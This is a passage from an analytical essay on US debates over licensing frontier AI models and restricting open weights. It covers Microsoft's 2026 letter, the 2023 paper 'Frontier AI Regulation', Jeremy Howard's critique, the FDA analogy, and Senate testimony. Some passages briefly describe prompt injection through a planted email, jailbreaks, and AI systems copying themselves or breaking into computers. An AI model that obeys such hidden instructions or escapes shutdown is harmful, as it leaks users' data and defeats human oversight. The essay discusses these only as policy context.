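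Microsoft has moved a long way from its 2023 plan on open weights. Its open letter from July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had been signed by more than 270 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, by early August. The letter accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it opposes prohibiting open weights and asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders may not be able to detect the failures of closed models.

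The letter does not repeat or withdraw the licensing plan. Microsoft could support both licensing and open models if the license covered only a few models and the open ones stayed below the threshold. But the reasoning has changed. In 2023 Smith wanted rules that would "anticipate and get ahead of the risks", whereas the letter favors protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A rule that kept every highly capable model inside licensed data centers would be hard to justify by the letter's standard, since it would apply before a model had harmed anyone.

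The new position also fits Microsoft's commercial interests. The Decoder titled an article *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket about a related argument by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explains that if customers can easily swap one model for another, models become cheaper and more of the money goes to whoever sells the computing power and tools around them. Azure brought in more than $75 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and Microsoft's catalog offers over 11,000 models from many developers. Microsoft still owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but it can now profit from almost any model a customer chooses, open or closed, as long as the customer runs it on Azure.

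## The July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation"

Altman and Smith had each called for licensing but said little about why rules on particular uses of AI would not be enough. Anderljung and colleagues made that argument in July 2023. Their paper has 24 authors from universities, research institutes and companies, including four affiliated with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft. Being listed as an author did not mean that a person or their employer endorsed every claim, and the paper notes some points on which its authors disagreed.

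"Frontier AI Regulation" was more cautious about licensing than Altman had been when he answered Kennedy. It treated licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards and did not recommend it for the models of 2023.

### Why wait-and-see might fail

"Frontier AI Regulation" gives three problems as reasons to act before release. It calls the first the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers train larger models, average prediction error falls smoothly, but ability at a particular task can jump. Language models had suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face), unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi.

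Some researchers had called these jumps a mirage, arguing that a model's answers may get steadily closer to the truth but seem to improve suddenly if a test only marks them right or wrong. "Frontier AI Regulation" replied that all-or-nothing results are often what people care about, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure would predict the result. This is a good reply for a regulator, because an official who can't tell when a model will start passing a test for a dangerous capability has the same problem whether the jump is real or comes from the scoring.

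Users also find abilities that developers missed. Telling a model to reason step by step can improve its answers, and so can connecting it to a calculator or a search engine. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A model that passed its tests may become more capable, or fail in new ways, without any change to its weights.

The deployment safety problem is that developers could not reliably stop people from misusing a model even when they knew what it could do. Besides jailbreaks, "Frontier AI Regulation" describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient might contain instructions for their AI assistant to send private data to a stranger. Developers often could not tell whether a request was harmful, because a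 model might do much the same copywriting for a company that wants an internal newsletter as for a propagandist who wants disinformation.

The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft. Nvidia published StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, in February 2019, and its portraits appeared on fake social media accounts the same year. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a language model that outperformed it.

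These cases don't all support the same policy. A rule about publishing weights could have delayed the spread of StyleGAN, but it wouldn't have stopped DeepMind, a rich rival, from training its own model. "Frontier AI Regulation" also says that its examples are not necessarily typical and that some were harmless.

The three problems make a stronger case together than any one does alone. A developer may learn that it should have kept a model's weights private only after publishing them. Rules for hospitals, banks or power plants would not help much then, because criminals and hostile governments, who are the most likely to misuse the model, don't follow such rules.

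### Standards, visibility and compliance

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes three "building blocks." First, developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would write safety standards, which could later become law. Second, required disclosures, audits and protection for whistleblowers would let regulators see what companies were building. Third, the government would need a way to make companies comply.

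The standards were the weakest building block in 2023 because the tests they depended on barely existed. "Frontier AI Regulation" describes the tests then available for dangerous capabilities as mostly qualitative and improvised for each model. It calls for tests that are consistent across models, rely less on the tester's judgment and strongly indicate real danger. It also calls for evaluations of "controllability", or how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends, and says these will probably be harder still.

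Even so, "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed an initial set of standards. A developer would assess the model's risks, let outside experts examine it, decide how to deploy it based on the results, and reassess it as new information came in. These steps were not very controversial among specialists. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading AI labs should assess risks before deployment, and the same share supported third-party audits. The harder question was whether officials should be able to stop a company that carried out these steps badly.

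"Frontier AI Regulation" counts a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. This increase is now usually called marginal risk. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little. Under this test, one company's open release makes the next company's similar release look safer.

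### When a license would be justified

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be justified only if there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appeared inadequate. They warned that licensing "present-day AI systems" could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. But they thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models might be dangerous enough to regulate, so licensing could have been only a year or two away.

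A developer would keep its deployment license only while it continued to meet the safety standards. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives another reason for a development license, besides theft and early internal use. A company might use a model privately to develop valuable products and never release it, so a deployment license would never apply. The paper also suggests subsidies to help smaller developers with the cost.

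"Frontier AI Regulation" draws comparisons with other industries that support different parts of this scheme. Drug approval is a precedent for the deployment license. Experimental aircraft are a precedent for regulating research, because a test flight can kill people before the manufacturer sells a plane. The rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins are the closest precedent for regulating weights, because they cover most people who hold the material, whoever first produced it. A license built on that model would cover everyone who downloaded the weights as well as the developer. It would be very hard to administer for a file with thousands of holders, a difficulty that "Frontier AI Regulation" doesn't discuss.

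"Frontier AI Regulation" warns that a government that regulated too soon might write immature practices into law, burden safety research along with other AI work, or create an agency that knew much less than the companies it supervised. The paper calls for investment in tests and expert staff first. A lack of public support was not the main obstacle. The paper cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70%. It also quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, who had told senators that sufficiently capable models should not be freely shared.

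### The four risk tiers

The paper's most concrete proposal is a scale that matches a model's assessed risk to a rule for deploying it.

| Result of the assessment | The authors' example | Deployment rule |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions from frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Possible limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties, and careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
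| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict pathogens that escape them | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and bans on certain uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

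The least restrictive tier is harder to qualify for than its example suggests. The model must be "incredibly unlikely" to pose severe risks even after other people have substantially improved it, so showing that it was harmless at release would not be enough.

The second tier's restrictions can expire, since a model could move to the first tier if no clear evidence of severe risk appears during the monitoring period. Only the second tier's rule mentions weights, although the third tier's limits on fine-tuning would be hard to reconcile with publishing them.

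A model belongs in the second tier if testers have found no severe risk and in the third if they have found one, so a developer that tested badly could end up with the easier rule. Outside testers are meant to prevent this, and "Frontier AI Regulation" calls for giving them enough time, money and access to the model. But it does not say who would assign a model to its tier, or how likely a catastrophe must be before a risk counts as severe. Under a licensing system, an official would presumably decide both, using tests that the authors considered immature.

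### Where the 10²⁶ figure came from

The tiers apply to finished models, so a development license would need a different trigger. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that its definition of frontier models, which rests on what a model *could* do, is too imprecise for a law.

Toner and Fist, a co-author of the paper, later pointed out another drawback. A definition based on danger would eventually cover models far behind the leading ones, which is not what most people mean by "frontier". They preferred to define frontier models as those at or beyond the current state of the art, and some of the paper's authors also favored a similar definition.

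An appendix to the paper offers a simpler option. A law could presume that any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of computation might be dangerous, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". The authors thought this was perhaps more than anyone had yet used, and estimated that training a model with that much computation would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone.

"Frontier AI Regulation" does not claim that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. It states that "we do not have a definite recommendation", and none of the definitions it considers fully satisfied the authors, partly because of the effect of better algorithms described earlier.

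"Frontier AI Regulation" also considered regulating only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. This threshold would move automatically as regulators learned more. But a model that used less computation than the safe one might still be more dangerous because of a new algorithm or better data, and a regulator would need sensitive details of its design to know whether it was.

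"Frontier AI Regulation" also uses 10²⁶ FLOP as the limit of "an initial blanket exemption" for smaller models, and is more definite about this use. A clear exemption would spare universities and small companies from having to prove that their models were harmless. So 10²⁶ FLOP makes more sense as a level below which nobody would need permission than as an estimate of where the danger begins.

President Biden's executive order used the same figure three months later. No model had exceeded it by August 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models.

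### What the authors wrote about open release

"Frontier AI Regulation" describes open release as an important public good but favors an exception for frontier models. The paper says it might be prudent to keep potentially dangerous capabilities out of open release "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

They compared this to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the affected company has had time to fix it. But the delay could be longer than the comparison suggests. A software company can usually write a patch, but there may be no equivalent for a model that can help design a pathogen. Release might have to wait for better vaccines or better screening of DNA orders, and nobody could say when those would be good enough.

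"Frontier AI Regulation" is stricter in its passage on monitoring. It suggests repeating a light version of the risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and tightening the safeguards if a model has moved to a higher tier. For this to work, a developer should have the "legal and technical ability" to roll back a model at short notice. The paper gives "not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe" as an example of how to keep that ability. A footnote adds that it may be possible to update safeguards only if the model has not yet spread, for example because people use it only through an API.

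Roll-back differs from the other standards because it depends on how a developer releases a model as well as on what the model can do. Only a hosted model can meet the requirement, however well a published one does on its tests, because a developer can't withdraw published weights. The requirement also limits hosted models somewhat, since "Frontier AI Regulation" advises against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. But the paper lists roll-back among practices that "could" be prudent, and it describes a delay before open release, not a permanent ban.

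The last passage concerns models too small to need a license. Someone could download an open model trained with slightly less computation than the threshold and train it further until the total exceeded the threshold. "Frontier AI Regulation" therefore suggests that "minimal requirements" might apply to the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, that would mean models trained with as little as 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

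Their reason is much better for some of these models than for others. If a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company can reach the threshold by adding 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10% of the total. The company would have to supply 90% of the computation itself if it started from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and 99% if it started from one trained with 10²⁴. At that point it might as well train its own model from scratch. A better reason to regulate these smaller models would be that fine-tuning them takes little computation.

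The lower limit would also have affected much smaller developers. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $100 million, then 10²⁴ cost about $1 million. The largest LLaMA model would have fallen just below even this lower limit. Altman had wanted to leave open-source projects below his threshold alone, but this idea would have subjected some of them to rules that did not apply to hosted models of the same size. "Frontier AI Regulation" does not specify the minimal requirements. Notifying the government would be a small burden, but having to wait for its approval would amount to a second license just for open models.

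### Jeremy Howard's reply

On July 10, Jeremy Howard published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the fullest early criticism of the paper. Howard, a founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, began it as a "red team" review, a deliberate search for weaknesses. Two of the paper's authors gave him drafts, and a third, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his case. Howard's title refers to a retreat from the Enlightenment belief that ordinary people can be trusted with knowledge and power.

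Howard thought that if AI progress stalled, licensing would be unnecessary and might let a few companies capture a valuable market, but society could live with that. He was more worried about what licensing would do if AI became the most powerful technology in history.

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe. He compared such a model to a computer or a pen, which its maker can't prevent people from misusing. In his view, the only way to ensure safety is to keep the full model away from the public and offer a narrow service like ChatGPT. He concluded that the paper's safety guarantees were "incompatible with open source frontier models". An open model trained exactly like an approved hosted one could not offer the same guarantees, because anyone could fine-tune it.

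He was right about fine-tuning, but "Frontier AI Regulation" does not ask for guarantees. It proposes that developers reduce severe risks, and its first tier adds no restrictions. His conclusion holds for models with dangerous capabilities that only safeguards keep in check, but not for every large model that a license might cover, since some would be harmless even after fine-tuning.

Licensing would give some people the full model and leave everyone else with only the hosted version. Those with the weights could use them to build better models and pull further ahead. Howard feared that a company whose secret model supplied most people's information could shape what they believed. The company would also know more than the government trying to regulate it.

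People would try very hard to get the weights. Companies and governments could spend the roughly $100 million that GPT-4 may have cost, and others could steal the file or bribe or blackmail someone who had it. The law would then keep the weights from the people who obeyed it, but not from criminals. This is a serious objection, although leading companies already kept their weights private in 2023 and thieves already had a reason to want them. Licensing could have made this existing gap in access permanent by keeping out the open developers who were trying to close it.

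**Limits on computation would require mass surveillance.** Howard expected people to train large models together over the internet, perhaps on the graphics chips in gamers' computers. Stopping them would require monitoring built into every such chip. He quoted Shavit's own view, from another paper, that policing people's personal computers this way would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

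But Howard admitted that such a training campaign would be difficult to organize, and licensing could still restrain most companies even if a few volunteers evaded it. The authors had conceded part of his point, writing that if millions of people became able to train frontier models, it might be better to regulate how people use them and to defend against dangerous uses. Toner and Fist also worried that strict rules for large data centers would push developers toward scattered or less advanced chips, which would be harder to monitor.

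Howard argued that governments should regulate how AI is used. He reasoned that a model only turns some numbers into other numbers, so developing one can't cause harm until somebody connects it to something. He proposed holding people liable for harmful uses, requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protecting that infrastructure directly. He thought that making DNA printers safer, for example, would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

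This is good advice within limits, and "Frontier AI Regulation" also called for DNA companies to screen their orders. But the advice is hard to reconcile with Howard's own prediction that people will steal weights. If he is right, a developer who trains a dangerous model and stores it carelessly can put other people at risk without ever using it. Holding people liable for how they use a model also works poorly when the police can't find them.

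**A licensing board would have too much power.** New companies would need its permission before they could match the leading models, so the companies that make those models would have a strong reason to try to control the board. Howard thought the board might become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard argued that open models would help more people defend themselves. Most people are not "Bad Guys", he wrote, and society would be safer if experts everywhere could study the best models and find their dangers. Like Mostaque, he cited the success of open-source software, and he added the computer security principle that secrecy is a poor basis for safety. His argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders can find a flaw and send out a fix within days. It is weaker for pathogens, because a new vaccine takes much longer. Howard did not explain what to do about a model that helps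 attackers far more than defenders. "Frontier AI Regulation" left open which of the two future models would help more.

Finally, Howard believed there was time to wait. He cited an analysis that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, an estimate that now looks too low.

"Frontier AI Regulation" concedes more about the dangers of power than his essay suggests. It warns that licensing could centralize power in the companies that hold licenses, that officials might abuse their control over AI, and that rules based on industry expertise might favor industry. To limit these dangers, it proposes government action against abuses of market dominance and public support for access to low-risk, beneficial systems. To reduce regulatory capture, it suggests consulting many interest groups, rotating officials between roles, and making former regulators wait before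 working for the companies they regulated.

Competition law can keep a company from overcharging for its API, and subsidies can give more people access to low-risk systems, but none of these measures would let outsiders examine or change the most powerful models, which was the gap Howard cared about most. "Frontier AI Regulation" would have had to argue that this gap was worth accepting because the alternative was more dangerous. It makes that case for dangerous capabilities but says very little about how the public could live safely with the few companies that had them.

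### Does the comparison with drug approval hold?

The comparison with drugs has outlasted most of the paper's details. It usually refers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and *Certified Safe* describes how that agency got its power to approve new drugs. In 1937 a company checked a new liquid medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

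Today a company first studies a compound's toxicity and dosing, then runs several rounds of clinical trials under FDA supervision. Agency experts have six to ten months to review the results, and monitoring continues after approval.

Supporters of an "FDA for AI" value the evidence that this process produces. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the public knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell its product without approval also has a stronger motive to comply than one that can treat fines as a routine expense. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based partly on interviews with 20 experts, recommended an approval gate for foundation models, the broad models that other companies build products on. The report found these models at least as complex as the riskiest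 class of medical devices.

The comparison with drug approval is weakest on what a developer would have to prove. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular illness, and a trial can compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't, but a general-purpose model has no defined set of uses to test. In January 2024, the AI Now Institute wrote that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, and that identifying every possible harm of a foundation model in advance might be intractable. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the analogy in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* cites on the difficulty of listing every requirement.

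*Certified Safe* nevertheless supports approval, based mainly on how aircraft are approved. The regulator would authorize training, then work with the developer during the training run on a list of requirements for that model. For each requirement, the developer would have to plan an experiment to show that the model met it. This gives regulators a procedure for writing the list, but not a way to know whether it is complete.

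A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas users can fine-tune a published model until it no longer resembles the version that officials tested. A drug recall can work even if it is slow. In 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the drug. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to require sites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to withdraw dangerous ones, though this would only stop new downloads.

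Other critics think the FDA is a bad example even for drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, blames the agency's delays in approving heart drugs called beta blockers for thousands of deaths a year. The public notices when an approved drug harms people, but not when people die waiting for one, so officials have reason to be too careful. The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays in use.

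That contrast is misleading, because most of those years are spent discovering and testing the drug, not on the FDA's review. But even a six-to-ten-month review would use up much of a model's useful life. The essay also argues that large companies could survive such delays but startups, university labs and open-source developers could not, and that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. The Cato Institute (2026), which favors limited government, adds that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike.

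These critics were responding to a real possibility. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the government was considering an order under which new models would be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

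By July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that industry and the administration might agree on a different model: FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. The drug comparison still had a prominent supporter in Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who called that October for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

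## Senate testimony on open release

Four weeks before Altman's hearing, Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, urged senators to support AI licensing, partly because some developers were publishing their models. He testified on April 19, 2023, to an Armed Services subcommittee examining how the military could use AI. Its chairman, Joe Manchin, asked what Congress could learn from having done so little when the internet was new. Matheny replied that "we need a licensing regime", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wanted it to cover the models companies were building, the computation they used, and trained models that developers were releasing as open source, which left other people free to misuse them.

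"I think we need to prevent that," Matheny added, which could have meant either the misuse or the publishing. He was clearer next, saying the government should be able to say that tools above a certain size and level of capability "can't be freely shared around the world". He was therefore asking for a limit on open release as well as a license, though only for large and capable models.

He had not put either request in writing. In March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) had suggested only that officials "consider creating a regulatory framework". His prepared statement for the April hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), mentions licensing only for exports of advanced chips. For models, it proposes a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Companies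 would have to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations (a smaller unit than FLOP), and trained models with more than 100 billion parameters. They would have to report both developing and distributing such a model, but the proposal would not have let the government stop them from doing either.

The last of those figures would have covered GPT-3 but none of the LLaMA models, although some of them outperformed GPT-3. Matheny's spoken proposal added capability as a second criterion alongside size, but he seems to have required both, so the limit on sharing might still not have applied to a small but unusually capable model.

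Matheny named cyber weapons, biological weapons and mass disinformation as the main dangers, but cited no tests of whether existing models could help with them. He seemed at least as worried about theft as about publication. When Senator Eric Schmitt asked what kept him up at night, he said the most likely bad outcome involved models that adversaries had stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He thought the best argument for a pause in AI development was that American labs needed time to fix their cybersecurity.

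Manchin responded to the licensing proposal by talking about faked videos and did not ask how a limit on sharing would work. The other two witnesses, from the defense companies Palantir and Shift5, talked mostly about protecting AI systems' training data and testing the systems by attacking them. Manchin then asked all three witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days.

### The hearing of July 25, 2023

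Senators discussed open release at more length in July, when Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from three witnesses. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which had just launched Claude 2. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

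In his opening remarks, before the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal said he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He saw bipartisan agreement forming on rules that included a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI development. The witnesses mostly supported him, but they wanted different things.

| Witness | A license? | Tests before release? | An end to open release? |
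|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny (April) | Yes | Security guarantees before deployment | Yes, above a certain size and capability |
| Amodei | Not by name | Yes, and models would have to pass | No, but he opposed "uncontrolled release" of more powerful models |
| Bengio | Yes, for developers and anyone else with access | Yes, with independent audits | Yes, for large pretrained models |
| Russell | Yes, for providers | Yes, and providers would have to prove safety | No, but he proposed duties that open developers could hardly meet |

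### Amodei on the scaling of open models

Amodei told Blumenthal that the benefits of small and medium-sized open models might outweigh the costs, and that the risks were "relatively limited" even for the most capable ones released by then. But he called it "a very dangerous path" for developers to keep publishing weights as their models grew.

Amodei (2023) gave the growth rates behind this worry in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He estimated that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures give a 6- to 20-fold improvement every year, or about 30- to 8,000-fold over the two to three years that Amodei wanted Congress to plan for.

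The same figures give a rough idea of when open models might have become large enough to worry Amodei. Excluding algorithmic gains, they imply that the computation used for a training run was growing about 3- to 10-fold a year. An open developer that started from the largest LLaMA model and kept pace would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two years at the fastest rate and about five at the slowest. Amodei could therefore consider existing open models fairly safe and still want rules soon.

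He told the senators that a company can monitor and change a model it hosts, but that an uncontrolled release is "entirely out of your hands". He also thought "open source" was a misleading name for what Meta was doing. The term usually brings to mind small developers who improve one another's work, whereas these models came from companies that could spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He wanted those companies' obligations treated separately.

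Amodei did not rule out open release. He said there might be ways to publish a model with safeguards that were harder to remove, and he urged the committee to challenge supporters of open models to find them.

Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the study tested whether AI systems could supply it. The systems could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected a substantial risk that in two to three years they would be able to fill in all the missing pieces if nobody added safeguards.

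The study Amodei cited was better evidence than most witnesses offered, because it compared the models with what people could already look up. But he described its results only in general terms and offered senators the details in private, so outsiders could not check them. His forecast also depended on a "straightforward extrapolation", and the study could not show that progress would continue at the same rate.

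Anthropic's response to the study is relevant to open models, although they were not the study's main subject. The company trained its models to refuse more of the dangerous requests and built systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules. Neither measure would have reliably restrained someone who had downloaded the weights.

**Amodei asked for tests but did not ask for a license by name.** He wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before any release to customers or the public. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specializes in measurement, oversee the process. At the hearing he said he was open to either a new agency or an existing one. If NIST or another official body had to accept the results before release, the tests would in effect have been a licensing requirement.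 Amodei described the aim as "prior restraint".

It is unclear how much Amodei's tests would have affected small open developers. He introduced them as a requirement for "new and more powerful models", but also suggested that Congress could mandate them "for all models". A mandate for all models would have covered the smaller open models that he told Blumenthal were not seriously dangerous.

Blumenthal asked Amodei whether the law should require "safety brakes", a way to shut down a system that gets out of control. Amodei agreed, and predicted that at least once, developers would test a model, think it was safe and then find out that it wasn't. He therefore wanted a way to recall or modify models after release. Nobody can recall published weights, so this is a stronger argument against publishing the weights of very capable models than anything he said directly about open source.

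Anthropic had a commercial interest in limiting open release, since it sold hosted access to its own models. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's reported $300 million investment for at least 10% of Anthropic. He feared that one, two or three corporations would control AI. Limits on open release could have made that more likely, but Hawley did not ask about them.

### Bengio's license to hold the weights

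Bengio raised open models early in the hearing, in answer to a question about elections. He said someone could take a published model and cheaply tune it to act as an internet troll, without paying the roughly $100 million that training such a model might cost. At first he said he didn't know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited solutions, Bengio suggested that governments could stop companies from "releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought this was feasible because very few companies could train one.

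Near the end of the hearing, Bengio asked for something milder than a halt. He said the government should define what makes a system dangerous, keep that definition up to date, and make sure that future systems are "very carefully evaluated" against it before release. Under this rule, a developer could publish a large model that passed the evaluation. Bengio may have meant the halt as a stopgap until evaluations were ready, but he did not say so.

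Yoshua Bengio gave the strictest version of his proposal in his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). He recommended limiting access to the source code and weights of advanced models to people and organizations "with the appropriate licensing". The limit would apply "beyond a critical threshold of competency", for which he gave no figure. He compared this limit to the rules about who may fly a passenger jet or hold a security clearance.

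Unlike the licenses Altman and Smith proposed, a license of this kind would cover the people who receive a model as well as the company that trains it. A developer could not put the weights on a public website, even if the model had good test results, because most of the people downloading them would have no license. The developer could still give the weights to a licensed university, much as Meta did with LLaMA, but the government would decide who qualified and could punish anyone who passed the weights on.

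Bengio saw that this could concentrate power in a few licensed companies, so he wanted a substantial share of the license holders to be organizations with a duty to spread the benefits, through public funding or goals that serve the global public. This partly answers Howard's objection that only big companies would have the full model. A public laboratory could study it, although a startup or volunteer programmer still could not.

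He proposed several other controls, including registration of models trained above a set amount of computation and criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research like those in medicine. He explained that universities usually couldn't afford to train very large models, but a rich bad actor could use their published code to build something dangerous.

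Bengio had long supported open source and said that only a "tiny minority" of open code could be dangerous. To explain why he made an exception for that minority, he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. The comparison doesn't help a regulator much, because the hard part is deciding which models are that dangerous.

He offered less evidence than Amodei about what publishing weights would add to the danger. In one of his examples, non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Russell cited the same experiment, in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four such pathogens within an hour. The passage Russell quoted includes no comparison with what the students could have found without a chatbot. GPT-4 was also a hosted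 model, so the experiment is evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were weak, as well as a reason to worry about models without safeguards.

Bengio estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI less likely by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain the calculation, and he expected some bad actors to ignore the rules.

Most of the discussion of access for researchers was about social media. Senator Klobuchar asked about a bill that would make platforms share data with academics. Russell told her that he had negotiated with a large platform for three years before it backed out, and that an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had heard about ten such stories. In his prepared statement, he also asked for mandatory research access to AI systems that deal with large numbers of citizens. Amodei supported the National AI Research Resource, a public computing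 program that could fund independent work on testing. None of these proposals would have required a company to publish its weights. Under Bengio's plan, academics with a license could have held the weights of the most advanced models.

### Russell on recall and liability

Russell (2023) wrote in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that licensing providers and registering what they make are together a "prerequisite for effective regulation". He would license the company and register its hardware, its software and possibly its large training runs. He didn't think this had to be onerous, noting that some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year even though restaurants need about ten kinds of permit.

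The safety requirements would be much harder to meet than the paperwork. As with medicines and aircraft, a provider would have to show that its system met set criteria before selling or deploying it. Russell said, "If that's not possible, so be it." He admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threatened human survival. He proposed starting with behavior that no system should show, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists build biological weapons or defaming real people.

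A system that broke one of these rules would have to leave the market until its provider could show that it would never do so again. Russell thought the threat of going out of business would make companies spend money on understanding their models. He believed no government agency could match the industry's resources, and estimated that startups working toward AGI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month.

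Russell's rule against defamation would have been hard on every developer. He described how ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against an American law professor. Language models made things up so often in 2023 that a strict recall rule might have removed most chatbots from the market, whether or not their weights were public.

Blumenthal, a former Connecticut attorney general, remembered that many consumers did nothing when a company recalled an ordinary product. Someone using a downloaded model to commit a crime has even less reason to cooperate with a recall.

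Russell's "termination obligation" would have been still harder for open developers to meet. Providers would have to build in an effective way to shut down a system and "any copies or derived active artefacts created by that system", and to use the mechanism under certain conditions, such as when the system began to copy itself. A developer that published its weights would have to include a shutdown mechanism that worked on other people's computers and that those people couldn't remove. A strict version of this duty might have had much the same effect as a ban on open weights, though Russell did not ask Congress for one.

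He also raised the possibility of making developers liable for harm. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb with it, he said, a warning label would not free the company from responsibility. He thought people who publish models "ripe for misuse" should consider whether they might be liable too, though he admitted it was unclear where the liability should fall. He also wanted investigators to be able to trace harmful output to the model that produced it and to that model's source.

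Liability might discourage a large company like Meta, which has a lot of money to lose. It would do less to stop an anonymous group or a developer abroad, and it can't help at all if nobody can tell which model caused the harm.

Russell doubted that the government could police the spread of software. He suggested that computers could instead run only demonstrably safe programs. At first, a computer might only check for an authorized producer's digital signature. Eventually, each program could carry a mathematical proof of its safety, which would avoid the need for "potentially restrictive licensing authorities". With signatures, a user who fine-tuned an open model would presumably need someone to authorize the new version. Proofs would restrict open developers less, since anyone could publish a model that had one, but Russell acknowledged that the science was not ready.

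### The missing witness

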